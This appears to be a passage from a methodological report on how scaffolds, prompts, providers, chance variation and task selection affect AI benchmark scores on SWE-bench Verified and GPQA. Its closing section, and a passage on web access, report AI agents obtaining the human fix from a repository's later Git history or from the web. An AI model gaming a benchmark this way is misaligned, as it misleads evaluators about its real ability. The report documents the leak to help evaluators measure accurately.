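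The developer's scaffold added 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. *DCAS* (2026), a paper on training models for coding agents, also concludes that scaffold complexity matters less as models improve. But different organisations produced the scores in the table, and the Gemini figure is uncertain. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) mentions another run of Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent, with a reported score of 69.6%. The two runs nominally used the same scaffold, but their scores differ by 4.6 points, more than twice the apparent advantage of Google's scaffold.

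Epoch AI reports a larger effect, finding that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. These are maximums, so a typical switch would change the score by less. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on the score.

### Epoch's upgrade in February 2026

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified set-up to version 2.0.0 and reran key models. Their scores rose, but Epoch doesn't give the size of the increase in its change log. Its default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. That is the right choice for comparing models, because a graph with both versions would show a jump in February 2026 that came from the new set-up but looked like progress in AI. Comparing one of Epoch's 2025 scores with a newer one is misleading for the same reason.

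The next day, Epoch added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds. Its page can therefore list the same model with a score from Epoch's simple loop and a score from a commercial product, which are different measurements. In March, Epoch had to add safeguards to keep its own tools for OpenAI models from overriding the ones built into Codex.

### Small gaps and large gaps

Six studies from the second half of 2026, or just before it, ran several models in several scaffolds. Three of them are those of Liu and Han, Zarzycki, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used command-line tasks from a benchmark named Terminal-Bench Pro. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw on GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages, and took only 50 of their 350 tasks from SWE-bench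 Verified. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, tested small models that a company could run on its own hardware. The last column gives the gap between a single model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

| Study | Tasks | Models | Scaffolds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 642, SWE-Bench Pro | 3 | 3 | up to 7.5 |
| Vats and Golev | 50, Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
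| Liu and Han | up to 445, SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 3 | 2 to 9 |
| Zarzycki | 413, SWE-bench-Live | 4 | 5 | 10 to 18 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350, mixed | 3 | 7 | 10 to 24 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 6 | 28 to 44 |

Sample size explains little of this, but it does weaken the study by Vats and Golev, who found most differences statistically indistinguishable from zero. They used 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points, and the 95% interval for their largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Their counts of solved tasks also imply that this gap was ten points, not the eight they report. Their results are therefore consistent with either no effect or quite a large one.

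Liu and Han have much better evidence for small gaps, because they also reran the same model in the same scaffold and used the difference between runs as a baseline. On the 45 hard tasks, a second run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching among Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On the larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between two scaffolds were at most 5 points, even after allowing for chance.

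One of their examples shows how comparing scaffolds on a single run can mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap when that run is considered alone.

The gap that Zhao and colleagues found is too large to be due to chance, though. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of their 100 tasks in OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent, and 22 in SWE-agent.

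#### Broken connections

Some very low scores come from a poor interface between the model, the scaffold and the grader. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this by testing the same model, GLM 5.1, and the same agent, OpenClaw, with two adapters. With a bare adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text. It scored 19.3%, and the grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches because they were badly formatted. With a full adapter, the model edited the files and the test software generated the patch from those edits. The score rose to 71.2%.

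Zarzycki found similar problems in ordinary use. gpt-oss-20b solved 66 issues in Codex but only two in mini-SWE-agent, which accepts a command only if it appears in the visible part of the reply. Some of the model's replies contained only reasoning, so the scaffold had no command to run. Codex was also at fault, because its instructions told models to edit files with a patch tool that was sometimes missing from the list of available tools. After a refusal, gpt-oss-20b called the missing tool again in 91.5% of the affected runs, compared with 7.7% for Qwen3-Coder, which usually found another way to make the change.

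Zhao and colleagues left parts out of two of their scaffolds. Their version of Agentless wrote one patch and skipped the testing stage. Their version of AutoCodeRover, which searches the code and then writes a patch, omitted its regression tests. Without these two scaffolds, the gap for GLM-4.7-Flash shrinks from 28 points to 9. It stays at 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral-Small, so the missing parts explain the large gap for only one of the three models. But Qwen3-Coder-Next's developer reports scores between 70.6% and 71.3% in three scaffolds, so its 22% in SWE-agent looks more like a problem with settings or limits than a fair measure of that model with that scaffold.

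Evaluators could catch many of these failures by reporting how often a run ends with something the grader can use. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports this rate for 45 SWE-bench tasks. OpenCode and another agent, Pi, ended cleanly in more than 87% of runs with each of four models, so up to about one run in eight could still fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the fix.

It isn't obvious that evaluators should remove every failure caused by a scaffold from a score. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. A programmer using OpenCode with this model would have the same problem, so the lower score accurately reflects how the two perform together, though it is misleading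 as a measure of the model's coding ability.

The connection doesn't explain the gaps in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, where every agent had a full adapter. Much of those gaps is due to one agent, GenericAgent, which came last with all three models and cost far less than most of the others. Without it and a variant of it, the gaps fall from 10–24 points to 4–10. Hermes Agent came first with every model, so the ranking was steadier than the size of the gaps suggests.

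#### Weak and strong models

Small models have the largest gaps in the table, and strong models seem to depend less on their scaffold. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap, but *SWE-Serve* (2026) found no benefit from developers' own scaffolds on a harder set of 53 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. These results suggest that a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model.

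A model's strength only partly explains how much its score depends on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran three Claude models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. On the easiest level, the gap between scaffolds was 23 points for Haiku, the weakest model, 7 for Sonnet and 13 for Opus, the strongest. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added tools and task-specific helper agents to a simple scaffold, and two large models scored 6 to 7 points higher on a programming benchmark than they had with mini-SWE-agent. Both had scored below 50% with mini-SWE-agent, which left plenty of room for improvement.

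A model's score can also depend on which scaffold it was trained with. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Devstral-Small, which Mistral developed with the company behind OpenHands, solved 54 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han report that in the *DCAS* experiments, models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. These results support OpenAI's argument, in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, that developers train a model to work with particular software.

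A ten-scaffold study of SWE-bench Pro is harder to assess. ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, reports that GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% depending on the scaffold, and that the scaffolds' ranking for one model was unrelated to their ranking for another. Failed connections could produce this pattern, and the summary gives no information about them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the newer GLM-5.3 scored almost the same in all three scaffolds.

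The studies that found small gaps between scaffolds are the better guide to leading models. If the model and scaffold connect properly, changing the scaffold probably changes a leading model's SWE-bench Verified score by less than five points. For a small open model, the change could be 20 points or more, so a single published score is a poor predictor of its score with a different scaffold.

### What the scaffold does to rankings

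A difference of five points, or 25 tasks, is enough to reorder the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) audited the leaderboard's public submissions and found two systems tied for first place with 396 tasks solved, and six more within 14 tasks of them. The audit also tested 29 pairs of neighbouring systems near the top, and no pair differed by more than chance could explain.

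Bulut analyzed 166 leaderboard runs covering a wider range of scores, and treated each system's ability as the sum of three parts: the model, the scaffold, and how well the two suit each other. The model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 38%. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and for those models the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

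Bulut therefore repeated the analysis with the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, the scaffold's fell to 14%, and how well particular models and scaffolds worked together made up the other 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The shares also depend on how much the models differ, and the model's share is large because the leaderboard covers three years of rapid progress. The scaffold could easily matter more between two models released in the same month.

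The fit between model and scaffold has a small effect on average, but a large one in some cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% with Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Bulut found 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The models' ranking reversed between scaffolds in two of those cases, both times with a small gap.

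Reversals can be much bigger among small models. In Zarzycki's tests, Nemotron beat Qwen3-Coder by 88 issues to 62 in mini-SWE-agent but lost by 79 to 101 in SWE-agent. A model can also get nearly the same score in two scaffolds while solving different issues. Qwen3-Coder solved 100 issues in DeepSeek's scaffold and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 were the same. Some of that mismatch would also appear between two runs in the same scaffold.

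### Tokens and cost

Scaffolds often change the cost of a run more than its score. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Over two runs, the model succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the costs of the three scaffolds differed by only 8%. A scaffold with a short prompt can still be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model needed 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step resends the history.

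Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the agent Goose. This figure is doubtful. Their numbers imply that Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or roughly 700 per turn. That is far too few if the count includes the conversation that the scaffold resends each turn, as the counts for the other two agents do. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap, and it may be the main one.

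### Web search and code execution

Web access can turn SWE-bench Verified into a test of finding the answer online, because the benchmark uses real bugs whose fixes are still on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disabled network access. Even offline, a model with a shell can find the fix if the container includes the project's later version history. When Zheng and colleagues deleted that history from their tasks in languages other than Python, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

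GPQA's questions are supposed to resist web search, but the evidence for this comes from tests on people. Skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% when the questions were new. The questions have since been published, and Epoch AI warns that an agent with a search tool may find a benchmark's original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it. Evaluators can block such sites, but they have to keep the blocklist up to date. A score obtained with search may therefore reflect copied answers, which show no knowledge of physics, or the ability to find a relevant textbook chapter and apply it correctly, which is useful but differs from the skill GPQA measures without tools.

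Code execution is less of a threat to the test, because running a program does the arithmetic without revealing the answer. That would help with a chemistry question that needs a long calculation, but hardly at all with the energy-level question, where the hard part is knowing which physical principle applies. Leading models already score about 96% on GPQA Diamond, so tools could add at most about four points. They can add far more on tests where scores are lower, as Grok 4's rise from 25.4% to 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam suggests.

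Scaffolds can also change scores on safety tests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, both directly and in three scaffolds. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. Each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and combines their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because it usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items could change scores by about 5 to 20 points. The map-reduce scaffold's effect also varied by model. On the flattery questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised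 Llama 4's by 18.8.

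## Prompts, model access and chance variation between runs

For GPQA, which is run without a scaffold, there is much better evidence that a gap of a few points between two scores may be chance than that prompts, temperatures and providers barely change a score. Many readers combine these two claims when they treat the remaining differences between test runs as too small to matter.

### Prompts and temperature

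The four code libraries that Epoch AI compared use different instructions and default temperatures for GPQA. To measure the effect of these choices, Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by the same amount when Epoch AI repeated runs with identical settings.

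This is weak evidence that prompts have no effect, because a test with 198 questions would usually miss an effect of three or four points. Detecting effects that small takes far more repetition.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between these two changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 answers per prompt, chance can't explain gaps that large. Over the whole test, however, GPT-4o did about equally well with both prompts.

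The effects of prompt wording on individual questions mostly cancel out in the total score. If a new wording moved the success rate on each question by about 20 points in a random direction, the score on 198 questions would typically move by 20/√198, or 1.4 points.

Telling the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed this instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right at least 51 times fell by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. A prompt change can therefore lower an all-k-correct score a lot while hardly affecting a majority-vote score.

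The position of the correct answer can matter more than the wording. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 20 small open reasoning models, averaging 64 runs for each setting. When they repeated a setting exactly, the average GPQA Diamond score changed by at most 0.7 points. Some public evaluation code always lists the correct answer as option A. Moving it to other positions changed the score by 1.1 to 12.4 points, depending on the model, and models generally scored highest with the answer at A.

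Four of these models came from DeepSeek, which had published GPQA Diamond scores for them. With the correct answer always at A, they scored 2.2 to 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek had reported, which is about the difference expected from the effect of position. Evaluators can avoid this bias by spreading the correct answers over all four letters, as Liquid AI does by shuffling the options.

These are small or older models, and a model that gets 95% of the questions right has much less room for such effects. For current models, the wording of a GPQA prompt probably matters little, but an evaluator should still shuffle the answer options.

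### How the provider changes the score

An open model's score also depends on which company runs it. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. It held everything else constant and ran each model four times with each provider. Every model's score varied with the provider, mostly because of faults in the service.

Some providers refused requests above a rate limit, and in this experiment a question counted as wrong if the retries also failed. Other providers cut replies off, either because their real token limit was lower than advertised or for no visible reason. A reasoning model usually gives its answer at the end, so a reply that stops early normally scores 0 even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss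 performed the same there at low, medium and high effort, and anyone who tested it only on Bedrock would have concluded that effort makes no difference.

If a model can answer 80% of the questions but 5% of its replies never arrive and are marked wrong, its expected score is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. Faults like this nearly always lower the score, and repeating the test doesn't remove them. Cut-offs may also harm models that think for a long time more than the number of cut-offs suggests, because these models' replies are the most likely to hit a limit.

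Epoch AI found that providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix serving bugs over time, but most readers want scores when a model is new. The developer's own service is the natural baseline for comparison, although evaluators may not want to send it private questions if its data security is weaker.

The programming interface can also change scores, especially for agents. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI report that the Responses API raises SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3% compared with OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the Chat Completions format. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect from splitting a model across two chips instead of one, which changed GPQA Diamond scores by at most 1.3 points.

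### The sampling error of a score

A score also contains error from chance, and its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model gets a randomly chosen question right with probability p. Its mark on that question is 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% on 198 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points. When two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. By the usual 95% standard, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which comes to 7.9 points. The table gives the results for both benchmarks, in percentage points:

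| Score | SE, 198 questions | Gap needed | SE, 500 tasks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

By this measure, the 1.9-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond is too small to show which model is better at such questions.

The formula covers two kinds of chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample of all the similar questions someone could have written. A model's score can vary with which questions the test contains and with which answers the model happens to give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. This report calls them question noise and run noise.

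The 64 runs by Zhu and colleagues make it possible to separate run noise from noise due to the choice of questions. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4% on GPQA Diamond, with single runs ranging from 61.1% to 75.8%. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average by 8.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.3 points, all of it run noise because the questions never changed. The formula gives 3.3 points for both kinds of noise together. Since variances add, run noise made up a little under half of the total variance, close to the half that Wang's statistical model predicts.

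The type of chance variation that matters depends on the comparison. If two evaluators test the same model on the same 198 questions, they share any luck in the choice of questions, so only run noise can make their scores differ by chance. A claim that one model is better at science than another has to allow for both run noise and luck in the choice of questions.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

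The 7.9-point threshold assumes that the two scores are independent, but models usually find the same questions hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each question. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when both models tend to succeed on the same questions, and subtracting it makes the error smaller.

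Suppose two models take GPQA Diamond once each. Both are right on 144 questions and both are wrong on 22. Model A alone is right on 23, and model B alone on 9. A therefore scores 84.3% and B 77.3%, a gap of 7.1 points. A reader who has only the two totals would need a gap of 7.7 points for statistical significance, so this one could be chance. A paired calculation uses the 32 questions where the models differ. It gives a standard error of √(32 − 14²/198)/198, or 2.8 points, which lowers the threshold to 5.5 points and makes the same gap statistically significant.

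This amount of disagreement is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. Pairing therefore lowers the threshold by roughly 30%. For two models scoring near 80%, it falls to about 5.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question. A reader comparing two launch announcements has only the total scores, so they have to use the wider threshold.

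### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging a model's score over several runs reduces the effect of chance variation between them. In an example by Miller, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance of its average score over K runs is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance for a single run. Four runs halve the variance, but even infinitely many would leave a third of it, because more runs don't add more questions to the test. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, a standard error of about 2.4 points would remain after any number of runs.

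Averaging helps more in a paired comparison, where much of the question noise has already cancelled. Wang calculates that for models scoring near 50% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, two independent single runs must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable from noise. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. Miller uses a stricter criterion for a test with 198 questions, requiring a true difference large enough for a paired test to detect it four times out of five. Under Miller's assumptions, that difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

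Averaging over more runs reduces chance variation but does not correct bias. If a provider cuts off long replies, a thousand runs through it would give a very precise score for the shortened replies, which could still differ from the score the model would get with its full replies.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove run noise, because doing so can change the score. For example, a model might answer true-or-false questions in one word, with a chance of success spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions. It would average 67%. At temperature 0 it would always give its most likely answer, so it would get every question right where its chance was above one half. Three quarters of the questions meet that condition, so the score would rise to 75%. For one-word answers, temperature 0 has the same effect as a majority vote over unlimited samples.

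The formula can also understate the error when questions come in related groups. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, because many of its questions concerned the same passage. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. If a model that does well on some of these tasks tends to do well on the rest, the benchmark's 500 tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would, and the thresholds in the table are too low.

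### Epoch's check of developers' scores

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results for eight models with the scores that developers had published. For each model, it divided the gap by the standard error of its own score and called the gap significant if the result exceeded 1.96. The last column shows how large a gap had to be to count, in percentage points:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's SE | Gap needed |
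|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

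None of the gaps was significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and said it had no evidence of developers inflating their scores with majority votes.

The test is too weak to detect the effect of voting on any single model's score. Extra attempts raised Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score by 3.7 points, less than the gap required in every row of the table. A developer could have published a majority-vote score as an ordinary one and still passed the test.

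The test is also weaker than it needed to be. Epoch's standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, but both scores in each row come from the same 198 questions, so chance differences between them should come only from variation between runs. If Epoch and the developer had each averaged 16 runs, a gap of two points would usually have been detectable.

One row wrongly lists Claude Opus 4.1's score on GPQA Diamond as 74.9%. The score is 80.9% in Anthropic's results table, which Willison (2025) transcribes in *Claude Opus 4.1*. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* adds that the model used extended thinking, with up to 64,000 tokens. In Anthropic's *Claude 4*, 74.9% is the score of the older Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking.

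With the right figure, the gap is 7.7 points, or 2.4 standard errors, and Opus 4.1 fails the test. The wrong entry hid what was probably a difference in protocol between the two organisations, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch's 73.2% looks like a score without extended thinking. Extended thinking added 4.7 points to Opus 4's score, and chance could easily account for the other three points.

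The Mistral row doesn't test a developer's claim either, since Mistral had published no GPQA score and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. In the other six rows, the developers' scores average about one point higher. If all six companies had added around four points by voting, an average difference that small would be unlikely. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that developers don't generally inflate their scores, but it can't rule out inflation by any particular company.

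Some discrepancies are too large to attribute to chance. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, for example, was more than three times Epoch's standard error.

### Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified

An agent has many more chances than a question-answering model to go a different way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two scaffolds, at the developer's suggested temperature and at 0, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. That made 60,000 attempts. The table gives three of the six pairings of model and scaffold, with the lowest and highest of the ten runs in brackets:

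| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (61.8–65.0) | 63.8% (60.6–66.6) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (28.8–32.4) | 20.4% (18.2–21.4) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (21.4–26.4) | 22.3% (19.8–25.2) |

Across all 12 combinations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs would normally differ by less, because this range compares the extremes of ten. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 1.7 points, and by more than 4.2 points only one time in 20.

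Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs any more alike, although in theory it should make the model produce the same text every time. Computers round numbers during the calculation, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django splits lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in only one file, on the assumption that the code was there, and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

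Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. Epoch's result for gpt-oss on GPQA therefore doesn't carry over to agents, and a library that sets the temperature to 0 by default could badly understate the scores of models like DeepSWE-preview.

Most variation between runs comes from tasks that a model solves in some runs but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one set-up of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Stronger models are sometimes more consistent. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 three times each on a web-programming benchmark scored from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.004 for Fable 5 but about 0.025 for the other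 two. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the main results, so their order there doesn't show which is better.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. To detect a true difference of Δ points four times out of five, with a standard deviation of σ between runs, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ at 1.5, a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts at a task for each agent. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run, which is too little to rule out chance. Even 36 runs only establish which agent is better on these 500 tasks, since the calculation leaves out question noise.

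Anthropic's five-trial averages for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified differ by half a point. These averages are more reliable than single runs, but the gap is still too small to show which model is better. If run noise makes up half the variance at that score level, it alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.3 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by half a point.

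## Which tasks are run, and on what machines

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but many published scores cover fewer. Each task needs a working copy of an old software project, and some copies don't work properly on some evaluators' machines, however good the model's repair is. The machines also affect results on the remaining tasks, because an attempt can run out of memory or time, and sometimes the machine contains the answer.

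### Why evaluators leave tasks out

The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out typically have tests that need network access, or a version of the project that is incompatible with the other software the task specifies. Part of the problem comes from how evaluators build the containers. SWE-bench's original build scripts download each project's dependencies, generally without specifying a version. Two containers built from the same instructions a year apart can therefore hold different software. If a package is no longer available online, the build fails. This may happen more often as the tasks age, since some of the issues date from 2015.

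To avoid these problems, Epoch AI published ready-made containers, including one for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A container that builds without errors can still fail to run the tests reliably, so Epoch scores only 484 tasks. Other evaluators have used other sets:

| Tasks | Used by | Left out | What a score of 80% could be on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | OpenAI, for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 | 23 | 76.3% to 80.9% |
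| 484 | Epoch AI | 16 | 77.4% to 80.6% |
| 489 | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 | 78.2% to 80.4% |
| 500 | Anthropic, for later models | 0 | 80% |

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's smaller set for o3 and o4-mini down to infrastructure trouble. Anthropic eventually repaired the tasks it had been leaving out.

An evaluator can also keep a broken task and count it as a failure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) does this for every failure, whether the agent or the machine caused it, because changing the number of tasks can inflate a score. If 16 of the 500 tasks can't be completed on a certain machine and a model solves 80% of the others, it scores 80% with the 16 dropped and 77.4% with them counted as failures. Dropping them gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but counting them makes the score harder to manipulate, since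 nobody can drop a task just because the model failed it.

### How much the missing tasks matter

The ranges in the table come from assuming that the model would have failed every missing task, and then that it would have solved them all. A model that scores s on m of N tasks has solved s × m of them, so its score on the full set lies between

s × m / N and (s × m + N − m) / N.

A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks, for example, means that the model solved about 357. On all 500 tasks, it would score between 71.4% (357/500), if it failed the other 23, and 76.0% (380/500), if it solved them all. Omitting those 23 tasks could have raised its score by up to 3.5 points or lowered it by up to 1.1.

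The real effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's result on the bash-only leaderboard by 0.1 points. Epoch gives 59.9% for the full set and 59.8% for the smaller one. These figures are probably swapped, because one run over 500 tasks can produce 59.8% or 60.0% but nothing in between. If so, GPT-5 Mini solved 299 of the 500 tasks and 290 of Epoch's 484, so it solved nine of the missing 16, which is close to its success rate on the rest.

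Epoch's worst case is a difference of 3.2 points, for a model that solves all 484 tasks and none of the other 16. That is unlikely, because 11 of the 16 have each been solved at least once on version 1 of the bash-only leaderboard. If the other five were impossible and a model solved everything else, the difference would be one point.

The choice of set matters more for the strongest models, which fail so few tasks that the broken ones could make up most of their failures. A model that solves 95% of all 500 tasks fails 25. If those 25 include all 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out, the model scores 98.1% on Epoch's set, and if they include none, it scores 94.8%. The effect could also be large if an evaluator chose which tasks to drop after seeing the results.

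### Answers in the project's history

A repository contains a project's current files and its history, which the program Git stores as a series of changes called "commits". To prepare a task, SWE-bench's build script copied the whole repository, restored the files to their state before the human fix, and removed the link to GitHub. The copy's Git history could still contain later commits, including the fix.

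When Epoch AI published its containers, it warned that a model might reach those commits through the tags for later releases, or with a command that recovers unreferenced commits. Epoch thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this, but that future ones might.

In 2025 users found runs in which models had done something similar. The SWE-bench maintainers described the cause as an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide the later history and wrongly believed it was enough. They said that only recent models had exploited the gap, and only in a tiny fraction of runs. This is a rough impression, because they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check the stored runs. They released new containers without the later commits and did further clean-up in early 2026.

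The same leak persisted in related benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports it in SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench. Zheng and colleagues found that the clean-up code in SWE-bench Multilingual covered only Python projects. Some task descriptions mentioned a pull request number, so an agent could search the history for that number and copy the fix.

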